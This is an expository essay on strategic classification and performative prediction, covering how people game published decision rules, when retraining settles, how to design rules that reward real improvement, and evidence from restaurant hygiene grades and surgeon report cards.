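Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested how well people respond to a rule they can see. They asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative who was applying to college. An algorithm would score the application, and a bar chart showed each participant its true weights. Participants divided ten hours of preparation among either two features, a résumé and a cover letter, or four, with an interview and a LinkedIn profile added. The first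 four hours spent on a feature each raised it by 5 points, the next four by 2.5 and any further hours by 1.

| Features | Weights | Participants who found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, participants tended to spend too little time on the most important feature. With four features, they gave it an average of about four hours less than the best answer required. Eighteen of the 24 put time into the LinkedIn profile, although this was wasted. The task was hypothetical and the survey took only about five and a half minutes, so people with a real award at stake might do better, especially if they could pay for advice. But the results suggest that an authority can predict responses to a simple rule more safely than to a complicated one.

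Clumsy gaming sometimes helps the decision-maker, but Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that it can also make decisions worse than perfectly calculated gaming would. This happens when most of the people who misjudge the rule and fall short of the threshold deserved to pass. It can happen even if the decision-maker knows about these errors and adjusts the rule to allow for them.

### Whether the authority knows the costs

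The agency chose 70 because it knew that a point cost 1/20, but in practice it would have to guess the cost. If points cost half as much as it guessed, applicants could add 40 of them, and a threshold of 70 would admit everyone with an original score of 30 or more. If points cost twice as much, applicants could add only 10, and the agency would wrongly refuse everyone with an original score between 50 and 60.

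Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, argue that assuming known costs takes the "sting" out of Goodhart's law, because much of the difficulty in real policy comes from not knowing how people will respond. They study an authority that must commit to a single rule. They prove that if its estimate of the costs is wrong at all, there are populations for which a rule that looks perfect under that estimate does no better than chance. They construct those populations as worst cases, so the result is compatible with the spam test, where moderate errors did little damage. But they also find large losses in a much more ordinary setting, with two groups of people whose features follow bell curves, particularly when the rule uses many features.

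An authority that assumes gaming is very easy, to be safe, will set the threshold too high and shut out deserving people who cannot reach it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead have the authority list all the levels of difficulty it considers plausible and choose the rule whose worst result across that list is least bad. They give algorithms that find such a rule efficiently.

Suppose the benefit agency believes applicants can add 10 to 40 points to their scores. With a threshold of 70, it could be wrong about up to 20% of applicants. With a threshold of 75, it would be wrong about at most 15%, either by refusing people whose scores before gaming were between 50 and 65 or by paying people whose scores were between 35 and 50. If applicants turned out to add 20 points, the agency would wrongly refuse 5% of them with a threshold of 75 but make no mistakes with a threshold of 70.

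### Learning the costs by trial

An authority that can change its rule could instead publish one, see how people respond and adjust, but it might decide some claims wrongly along the way. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, ask how many mistakes this would take when people differ in what they can change and the authority does not know who can change what. If nobody gamed, an authority looking for a perfect rule among 1,000 candidates would need to make only about ten mistakes, because each could eliminate half of the remaining candidates. With gaming, the number of mistakes can be of the same order as the number of candidates, even if the authority sees everyone's features before and after they change them.

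An authority can learn more easily when people's options are limited. Shao and colleagues show that it can again eliminate half of the candidate rules with each mistake if each person can move only a certain distance and the authority sees their original features before choosing a rule. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) assume that each person has at most *k* possible changes. They prove that an authority can then learn, despite gaming, any type of rule it could learn from data without gaming. If it knows which changes are possible, the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of *k*. If it doesn't know, it can still learn as long as it has a list of possibilities that includes the right one.

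However, an authority that decides cases as they arrive and sees only the altered features may make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* itself. Benefit agencies are usually in this position, because they see the claim form and not the claimant's unaltered circumstances.

Limits on the number of possible changes matter a great deal. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that gaming can make a simple type of rule impossible to learn even when costs are very simple and the same for everyone. Much recent work still assumes that the authority knows what people can do. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) gives its algorithm access to the manipulation cost, and *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) describes a known map of possible changes as standard in its branch of the field.

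Even if an authority learned the costs of gaming correctly, those costs might not stay the same for long. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, point out that an authority's decisions affect what gaming will cost later. They propose choosing rules with those later costs in mind, and find that this curbs gaming better over time. For instance, after the benefit agency has used a threshold of 70 for a few years, advisers may have learned how to produce a 70 cheaply. If the cost of a point fell by half, the agency would be paying everyone from 30 up, just as it did when it first published a threshold of 50.

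## The case for updating the rule as people adapt

An authority can also update its rule without forecasting how people will respond. It publishes a rule, waits to see what applicants do, then fits a new rule to the new records and publishes that. Computer scientists call this retraining, and it is the usual way to keep a model working when its data change. The benefit agency would not need to know how hard it is for an applicant to gain a point, because the effects of any change in that difficulty would show up in the next batch of records.

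People may adapt to every new rule, so the updating could go on forever. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the first conditions under which retraining settles on a stable rule despite gaming.

### A model that changes its own data

The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers in a model, such as the weight on each feature. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, meaning that each combination of features and outcomes occurs with a fixed frequency. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying the model θ. Strategic classification is the special case in which people's best responses determine D(θ). The map does not include the reason the data change, so the theory needs only a limit on how strongly they change.

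The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from D(θ).

The loss ℓ measures the error on a single case. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data that resulted from using it, so officials who retrain it on that data get the same model back. A model can have either property without the other.

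In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so defeat itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a reply that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So if the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises, at least one forecast would come true if published.

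### The coin example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature *x* is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)*x*.

The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θ*x*, and the loss is the squared error. The coin's bias would be μ without the prediction's influence, and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the coin's actual chance towards the predicted one.

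Retraining sets θ to match the bias in the latest data, so each new θ equals μ plus ε times the old one. θ stops changing at the stable point, θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, a model fitted before any deployment has θ = 0.1. Retraining moves θ to 0.13, then 0.139, and it settles at about 0.143, below the optimum of 0.25.

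| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when *x* = 1 | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model gets the chances exactly right but has a larger error than the optimal model. The optimal model exaggerates, which makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Nobody could discover this from the stable model's data, because a θ of 0.25 would have an error of about 0.241 on that data and look like a mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

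They distinguish learning, which fits the data as they are, from steering, which moves people towards data that are easier to predict. Retraining involves only learning, so its prediction error is higher, but it is not necessarily worse for the people concerned. Suppose heads means repaying a loan, and *x* = −1 marks borrowers whom the bank considers risky and charges more. They repay 35.7% of the time under the stable model and 32.5% under the optimal one, so the bank gains accuracy partly by making more of them default.

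### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss and the distribution map meet three conditions.

- The loss is strongly convex. Plotted against θ, it forms a bowl whose curvature is at least γ, so any set of data clearly favours one model.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β times any change in the model or the data.
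- The sensitivity ε of the distribution map is less than γ/β. Sensitivity limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in θ, and the distance between two distributions is the least movement that would turn one into the other.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by εβ/γ or less. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds leave at most about a thousandth of the original distance. A companion theorem shows that the stable and optimal models lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* limits how fast the loss can change with the data. An authority whose public responds only weakly therefore loses little by retraining.

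If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Here no prediction is stable. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so the retrained model predicts 0, the outcome becomes 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated borrowers lowered their predicted risk by changing three of the ten features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. A larger ε made these changes easier. When ε was small, the model settled within a few rounds of retraining, although the theorem guaranteed this only for the smallest value they tried, 0.01. It never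 settled when ε was large. The borrowers' responses came from a formula, so the simulation tests the mathematics and not how real borrowers behave.

### Retraining the benefit threshold

The theorem does not cover the benefit agency, because the number of wrong decisions jumps whenever the threshold passes somebody's score. But the example is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the agency starts with a threshold of 50 and later finds out which applicants deserved the award. After each round, it moves to another whole-number threshold if that one would have led to fewer mistakes on the latest records.

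The first records show a cluster of applicants at exactly 50, none of whom deserved the award. A threshold of 51 would have kept them all out and wrongly refused only the 1% of applicants between 50 and 51. But once the agency publishes 51, a new cluster forms there. The agency raises the threshold by a point each round until it reaches 60, where half of the cluster deserves the award and a further rise would do more harm than good. The agency then wrongly pays everyone with a true score between 40 and 50, who make up 10% of applicants. A threshold of 70 would produce no mistakes, but the records give the agency no reason to try it.

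Now suppose that one applicant in ten, at every level of need, never inflates their score. Each rise in the threshold excludes more honest applicants who deserve the award. The threshold climbs to 59, where the records show that 50 would work better, so it returns to 50 and starts climbing again. An honest applicant with a true score of 55 would get the award in six rounds out of every ten.

This is an instance of a general result by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. In the standard model of strategic behaviour, stable points disappear if any fixed share of people, however small, do not respond strategically. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute this to the model's assumption that everyone calculates perfectly, which produces sharper jumps than real populations usually show. They propose a model with noisier responses, in which conclusions about stability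 are more robust.

### Strong feedback

Two papers from 2026 show how retraining can settle even when people respond strongly. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model cannot influence. His example is a video platform that gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch for longer. If a video's quality alone would earn it 10 minutes of viewing, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 more, retraining raises the prediction from 10 to 25 to 47.5 minutes and onwards without limit.

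The platform can stop this by adding a penalty for large predictions, a common technique called regularisation. With a penalty that halves each new prediction, the prediction settles at 20 minutes. This is far too low, since people watch for 40. But the prediction for a video of half the quality would settle at 10, so the platform still ranks videos correctly by quality.

An authority that only has to rank cases could accept that. However, Hardt assumes that the average outcome for people with given features combines a fixed signal with a response proportional to the prediction. Gamed benefit scores do not fit this pattern, because each new threshold changes how much need a given score indicates. He also notes that there may be no single stable point if conditions keep changing arbitrarily.

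Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make no assumption about how people respond. They point out that outcomes often jump where officials act on a cutoff. In Wisconsin, pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can receive extra help, and their actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

Their solution is to let the decision-maker choose at random among several models. The models come from a "no-regret" algorithm, which keeps updating a model so that the average error over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among all the models the algorithm has produced is close to stable. In the example that flips between 0 and 1, a stable mixture would switch between predicting 1/2 and predicting slightly less. Half the outcomes would then be 0 and half would be 1,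 and no fixed prediction would do better on them.

The mixture may still be inaccurate, because stability means only that no other model does better on the data the mixture produces. Choosing a model at random is also open to the same objection as allocating awards by lottery.

Strong feedback also increases the amount of data an authority needs. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies models that give a range of likely outcomes and guarantee how often the true outcome will fall inside it. If the strength of the feedback, *L*, is 1 or more, no method can guarantee a useful range at equilibrium in every case, however much data it has. If *L* is below 1, the data required grow by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − *L*)², which is about four times as much data when *L* is 0.5 and a hundred times as much when it is 0.9. The guarantee holds only on average across the population,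 so the ranges could be wrong much more often for a small group of claimants.

### An authority without competitors

How much an authority gives up by only retraining depends on how far it could steer people. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures this by the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm, a quantity called performative power, *P*. The paper proves that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4*LP* above the optimum, where *L* again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If *P* is zero, the firm therefore gains nothing from steering.

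Competition can remove performative power. In one model, two firms offer the same service, people choose whichever treats them better, and neither firm will run at a loss. If one firm demanded more than it had to, its customers would go to the other, so neither has this power at equilibrium. When many firms share the same population, each ends up close to the stable point that firms seek by retraining, whereas a monopoly can choose the optimal point.

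Hardt and colleagues wrote about digital platforms and competition law, but their reasoning also applies to a benefit agency, because a claimant cannot take the claim to another one. In their model, people spend no more on changing their features than the extra value the service gives them over their next best alternative. Suppose the award is worth 1 and a claimant could get help worth 0.4 from a charity, but only by giving up the award. The claimant would then spend at most 0.6 on reaching the threshold, enough for 12 points instead of the 20 possible without the charity's offer.

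This gives an authority more to gain from steering people than a competitive firm has, and gives the public more reason to fear it. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, because this would make their audiences easier to predict. A benefit agency could similarly favour claimants with steady hours and simple households, which would make its scores more accurate without reducing anyone's need. A firm that did this might lose customers, but only politics and the law could restrain the agency. An authority that only retrains at least doesn't set out to steer people, although its rules still change what they do.

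### Slow evidence and a moving rule

Retraining has practical advantages. Officials can use ordinary statistical methods and don't need to estimate how hard the rule is to game. They can also check whether the model has reached a stable point by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that the model was optimal, however, they would have to know how every other model would perform after deployment, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note in their survey.

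The same survey identifies time as a serious obstacle. Traffic may settle within hours of a change to a navigation system, but borrowers can take years to learn how a lender's model works, and the lender may then wait years more to see who defaults. For authorities that must learn from real responses and cannot simulate them, the survey states, "We know of no solution to this problem." If each round took the benefit agency two years, its climb from 50 to 60 would take twenty years. According to the survey, there is also no known real dataset that records how a population responded to a series of models, so experiments in the field rely on simulated responses.

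Rule-makers may never get some of the evidence. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), notes that a lender sees repayment records only for the loans it approved. Similarly, a benefit agency that never follows up with the people it refuses cannot find out how many of them deserved the benefit, so its records will make a harsh threshold look better than it is.

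Evidence can mislead even when it arrives promptly. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how far a model's error on a whole population can exceed its error on the sample used to train it. They illustrate these limits with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, about 3%, had changed on at least one recorded feature. For a model refitted to the changed records, the limit on the extra error was 0.3 on a standard scale, with 0.01 due to ordinary sampling and 0.29 due to the changed records.

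These are worst-case limits, and the actual error could be much smaller. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts, while everyone else does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues find that the model fitted before anyone responded has the best guarantee and that repeated retraining weakens that guarantee. The later records still help estimate how strongly people respond, so an authority could run a pilot to measure the response without adopting each refitted model as its new rule.

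The authority also has to choose how often to update. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, frequent updates work well when people respond weakly to the rule. When people respond strongly, it is better to gather more data before each update, which means fewer updates but more data overall. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) adds that who leads depends on how fast each side adapts relative to the other. If the authority updates slowly, people adapt to a settled rule, as in the basic game. If it updates faster than people adapt, they in effect move first and the authority responds. In some simple cases, this reversal benefits both sides.

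Fast updating harms claimants in a way that these models leave out. Claimants need time to learn a rule, collect documents and decide whether to apply, and someone who prepares for one threshold may face another by the time the agency reads the form. If the rule changes every month, publishing it gives people little more notice than keeping it secret. An authority could reduce this harm by announcing changes in advance and judging each claim by the rule in force when the claimant applied, but it would then be updating more slowly.

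### Whether a public rule should settle

Some practitioners think it is a mistake to look for a stable point in public decisions. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of applied work in government to call for "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking." They argue that a model, the officials who use it and the people it affects all keep changing together. For example, when a prosecutor's office uses a score to decide which cases get attention, the score affects which witnesses investigators interview and so which cases become strong.

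De Unánue and Sobrino's deeper objection is to treating the loss function as fixed. Researchers who study performative prediction take this measure of error as given and ask where retraining will lead. In government, De Unánue and Sobrino argue, people disagree about the objective itself, and their priorities may change as they see what the model does. They would have the people responsible for the policy choose the objective and revisit it regularly. An agency may begin by counting wrong payments and wrong refusals equally, then decide after a year of hardship cases that a wrong refusal is worse. That decision cannot come from retraining, and once officials have made it, the stable point under the old measure no longer matters.

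This criticism rests on experience and argument, not on a test of the two approaches. It also leaves a role for the theory. De Unánue and Sobrino turn to performative stability to evaluate a model that changes its own data, combined with continuous monitoring and officials with the power to change the objective.

They would judge a model by whether it improves on what the organisation does now, rather than by its distance from an ideal. By that standard, the agency that raised its threshold from 50 to 60 succeeded, since it cut wrong decisions from 20% of applicants to 10%. But the agency would not learn from that comparison that a threshold of 70 could have removed the rest. To find that out, it would have to try thresholds it would not have chosen from its own records, or estimate how applicants would respond to them.

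## The case for rules that reward real improvement

Some responses to a rule are welcome, although the benefit agency treated every point that applicants added as a distortion when it kept raising its threshold. People who know they will face a driving test take lessons, and most become better drivers. On this view, an authority should publish its rule and choose it so that the easiest way to get a favourable decision is to improve at whatever the authority cares about.

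Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when it is possible to design a rule that rewards real improvement. Like Hardt and colleagues, they doubt that rules stay secret. They also don't want a rule whose result nobody can influence, since it would give people no reason to do anything useful.

### When a student will study

In their example, a teacher wants a student to learn the material but sees only a test mark and a homework mark. The student has a fixed amount of time. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark. The student's effort produces the features (the two marks), and the teacher's rule combines these into a grade.

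Suppose an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the mark it targets, while an hour of study adds 2 points to each of the student's two marks. Studying is then the slower way to raise either mark alone, and whether the student studies depends on how much each mark counts.

| Weight of test in grade | Gain per hour of study | Gain per hour of cheating | Gain per hour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
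| 20% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Studying is the student's best strategy as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade. Matching an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all.

Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can match the marks from an hour of study with 24 minutes of each and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. No grading scheme can then make the student study, as long as higher marks never lower the grade and raising at least one mark always helps.

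The general test likewise compares one unit of the effort the authority wants with the least effort, spread over any activities, that would produce features at least as good. If less than one unit would be enough, no rule of this kind can induce the desired effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that otherwise a linear rule, which adds up the features with fixed weights, can induce it. Their proof uses linear programming duality, which guarantees that there are weights at which no other activity raises the score more per unit of effort than the desired one. A more elaborate formula therefore never succeeds where every weighted sum fails. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding the weights.

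When no set of weights encourages real improvement, the authority has to change what it measures or make it harder to fake. If supervising the test cut the gain from cheating from 5 points an hour to 3, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying to match an hour of study. The student would then study if the test counted for between 60% and 67% of the grade.

The theorem applies to one person who responds perfectly and an authority that knows what each kind of effort produces. In a class where some students cheat much more easily than others, the same weights may not work for everyone. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who do not fully understand the rule. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) shows that an authority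 may be able to induce improvement in the long run just by how it designs the classifier.

### Which improvements to encourage

In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) ask which rule would most raise the average quality of a population. People in their model start from different positions, and the planner sees only some of the features that matter. A car insurer, for instance, might see how fast customers drive and how sharply they brake, but not whether they use their phones at the wheel.

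If true quality is a weighted sum of all the features, the best linear rule keeps the weights on the visible features and drops the hidden ones. In this example, the insurer should weight speed and braking in proportion to their own effects on safety. A rule designed only to predict accidents might weight them differently. If drivers who brake sharply also tend to use their phones, it would give braking extra weight as a sign of phone use. Customers would then work too much on braking and too little on speed, and could keep using their phones.

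Pass-or-fail rules are harder to design because they affect only people just below the cutoff. In the benefit example, nobody below 30 or above 50 had any reason to respond to a threshold of 50. A planner who wants to encourage improvement must therefore find a cutoff with many people just below it, and ensure that the changes they would make to pass are valuable. The algorithm by Haghtalab and colleagues achieves at least a quarter of the largest possible gain, under some assumptions about the data and with a tool for finding crowded regions in them.

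### Why correlations are not enough

Both models assume that the authority knows which efforts produce real quality. Miller and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, nobody can reliably design rules that reward improvement. They measure improvement as the average change the rule causes in people's true outcomes, much as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug.

The proof starts from a hypothetical procedure for designing good incentives. Given the patterns in past records and how hard each feature is to change, the procedure either returns a rule that leads people to improve or indicates that no such rule exists.

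Suppose the software company from the earlier example uses this procedure to find out whether open-source contributions build skill. The company enters skill as the outcome and specifies that people can easily change their contributions but would find it far too hard to change anything else. If contributing builds skill, some rule will lead people to become better engineers, and the procedure will return one. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill, no such rule exists, and the procedure will fail to find one. Either way, the company learns the direction of cause and effect.

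The company could repeat this for every pair of directly linked variables and work out the direction of every link. Statisticians generally cannot do that from records alone, so the procedure cannot either. The proof assumes that people can always improve an outcome, on average, by changing one of its causes.

An agency that knows only correlations may predict well who will succeed, but it cannot tell whether rewarding a feature will help anyone succeed. Suppose a job centre notices that people who complete a training course find work sooner. The course may have taught them something useful, or they may have been more determined from the start. If determination explains the whole difference, a rule that favours people who complete the course will lead more people to take it without helping any of them find work.

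The job centre could find out by offering places at random and comparing how many people in each group find jobs. Miller and colleagues warn against relying on intuition instead, though they do not say that causes are impossible to learn. They cite a study suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, even though it sounds plausible that it would.

A rule can also encourage improvement by rewarding something that does not itself cause the outcome. Rewarding high exam marks encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to get them, even though a high mark does not itself make anyone knowledgeable. The authority therefore has to know both what causes the outcome and what people find easy to change.

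Rules based on causes may also become more accurate as people respond to them. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), people who are willing to change enough can move out of the range where their outcomes are hard to predict. They may also end up better off than if the authority had ignored their responses.

### Telling people what to change

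An authority can encourage improvement more directly by telling rejected people what would reverse the decision. Computer scientists call this algorithmic recourse, and they usually look for the change that would take the person the least effort. The software company might tell a rejected applicant that ten more open-source contributions would have secured an interview.

This is useful career advice if contributing builds skill, but otherwise the company is teaching the applicant to game its own rule. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes such advice as recommending "fooling the predictor". The easiest change often games the rule, since faking a sign of quality may take less effort than acquiring the quality.

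*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proposes that the model keep features people can game, because they help it predict, but that the advice recommend only changes that improve the true outcome. This preserves accuracy as long as people follow the advice and do not look for easier changes. An authority that publishes its whole rule cannot count on people doing so. König and colleagues would instead design the model to predict accurately both before and after people act on the advice, so that those who really improve can also expect to be accepted. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) extends this by designing the model and the advice together, and finds that advice based on causes substantially reduces the incentive to game.

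Even good advice can fail when places are limited. Suppose a college has 100 places and exactly 100 applicants score 70 or more. It tells 50 applicants who scored 65 to gain five points and apply again the next year, and all of them do. If the other applicants are much like the previous year's, 150 people will meet the old standard, and the college will have to reject 50 of them. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes accounting for this effect when choosing whom to advise and what target score to give them. In the paper's experiments, people who followed the advice were more likely to be accepted when their targets were personalised, but they also had to do more to reach those targets.

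### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection, and cities in the county gradually required them to display the card. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors deducted a fixed number of points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. A restaurant could see exactly what to fix, and most of the fixes would make its food safer.

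Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards raised their scores by an average of 4.4 points. The cards gave restaurants a financial reason to want better grades. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

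But scores also began to cluster at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the more likely explanation was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A, although some restaurants may have stopped improving once they could expect one. If inspectors did this, part of the rise in scores came from lenient inspections.

To test whether hygiene had really improved, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for illnesses that people usually catch from food with admissions for other digestive disorders, and compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. They estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut food-related admissions by 20%. The estimate became leading evidence for publishing simple scores, and officials elsewhere cited it when they introduced their own grades.

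Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the estimate did not hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and collected decades of illness reports. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, had struck Southern California in the years before grading began. Illness was already falling across the region when the grade cards appeared. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

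Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if its counties had introduced grading in 1998. None had, but the method produced much the same "effect" there. When they corrected the method and allowed for the outbreak, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from the one in the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The benefits would have had to reach ten counties in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of Los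 Angeles's more than 20,000 restaurants.

The outbreak is the better explanation, but grading may still have affected health. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues note that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the hospital result it is much harder to tell how much of the increase in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from lenient inspectors.

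Evidence from New York City has similar weaknesses. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections*, found that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But the city also offered more training and changed how often it inspected restaurants. In a separate comparison, infections fell almost as fast in the surrounding counties as in the city, by 7.5% a year against 8.8%. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters may have benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city, but they describe their result as an association, not proof of cause.

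### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that the states' data did not include. A surgeon could therefore improve a published death rate by operating better or, much more easily, by turning away risky patients.

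In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared trends in these two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They used records of elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, including about 1.77 million heart attack cases. Because a heart attack is an emergency, they assumed that hospitals could not choose which of these patients to admit. They could then check whether surgeons were choosing healthier patients from a population that had not become healthier.

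The evidence suggests that surgeons responded to report cards by choosing healthier patients. In states with report cards, the average illness of bypass patients, measured by their hospital use in the previous year, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such fall. Bypass surgery became more common after a heart attack, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

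The report cards had one of their intended benefits. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues considered higher quality, began to treat sicker heart attack patients. This suggests that the patients who most needed good care became more likely to get it.

But sicker patients did worse overall. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose significantly under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but not under another. Healthier patients gained slightly, and hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. They could not rule out that surgeons would improve over a longer period.

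In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, turning away a risky patient was an easy substitute for becoming a better surgeon. States could discourage this by adjusting more accurately for risk, or by judging hospitals on all their heart attack patients, including those they didn't operate on. Restaurants could not similarly choose easy inspections, although some evidently benefited from inspectors who rounded up their scores.

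### When people cannot improve, or should not

Some people cannot improve the features that count against them. A prisoner cannot change the age at which police first arrested him, even if it helps to predict whether he will reoffend. A parole board that ignores this age may make less accurate predictions, but using it may leave some prisoners with no way to earn release, however well they behave. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) lists the usual requirements for advice about what to change, including that the change should be possible in the real world and take reasonable effort. For some rejected people, no change meets these requirements.

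Benefits based on need raise a different problem. Suppose an agency pays £100 a week to anyone who earns less than £150 a week. Someone who earns £180 could cut her hours until she earns £140 and end up with £240. She has deceived no one, and the agency is right to pay her because she is now entitled to the benefit. If need is the true outcome, her change counts as improvement under Miller and colleagues' definition. A planner who used Haghtalab and colleagues' method with need as the measure of quality would look for the rule that made people as needy as possible.

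The agency can weaken this incentive by withdrawing the benefit gradually as earnings rise. But as long as it pays more to people who have less, it gives them some reason to have less. Rewarding improvement works best when people qualify by doing something the public wants more of, such as driving safely or keeping a kitchen clean. It works less well when they qualify through need or disability, which no authority wants to encourage.

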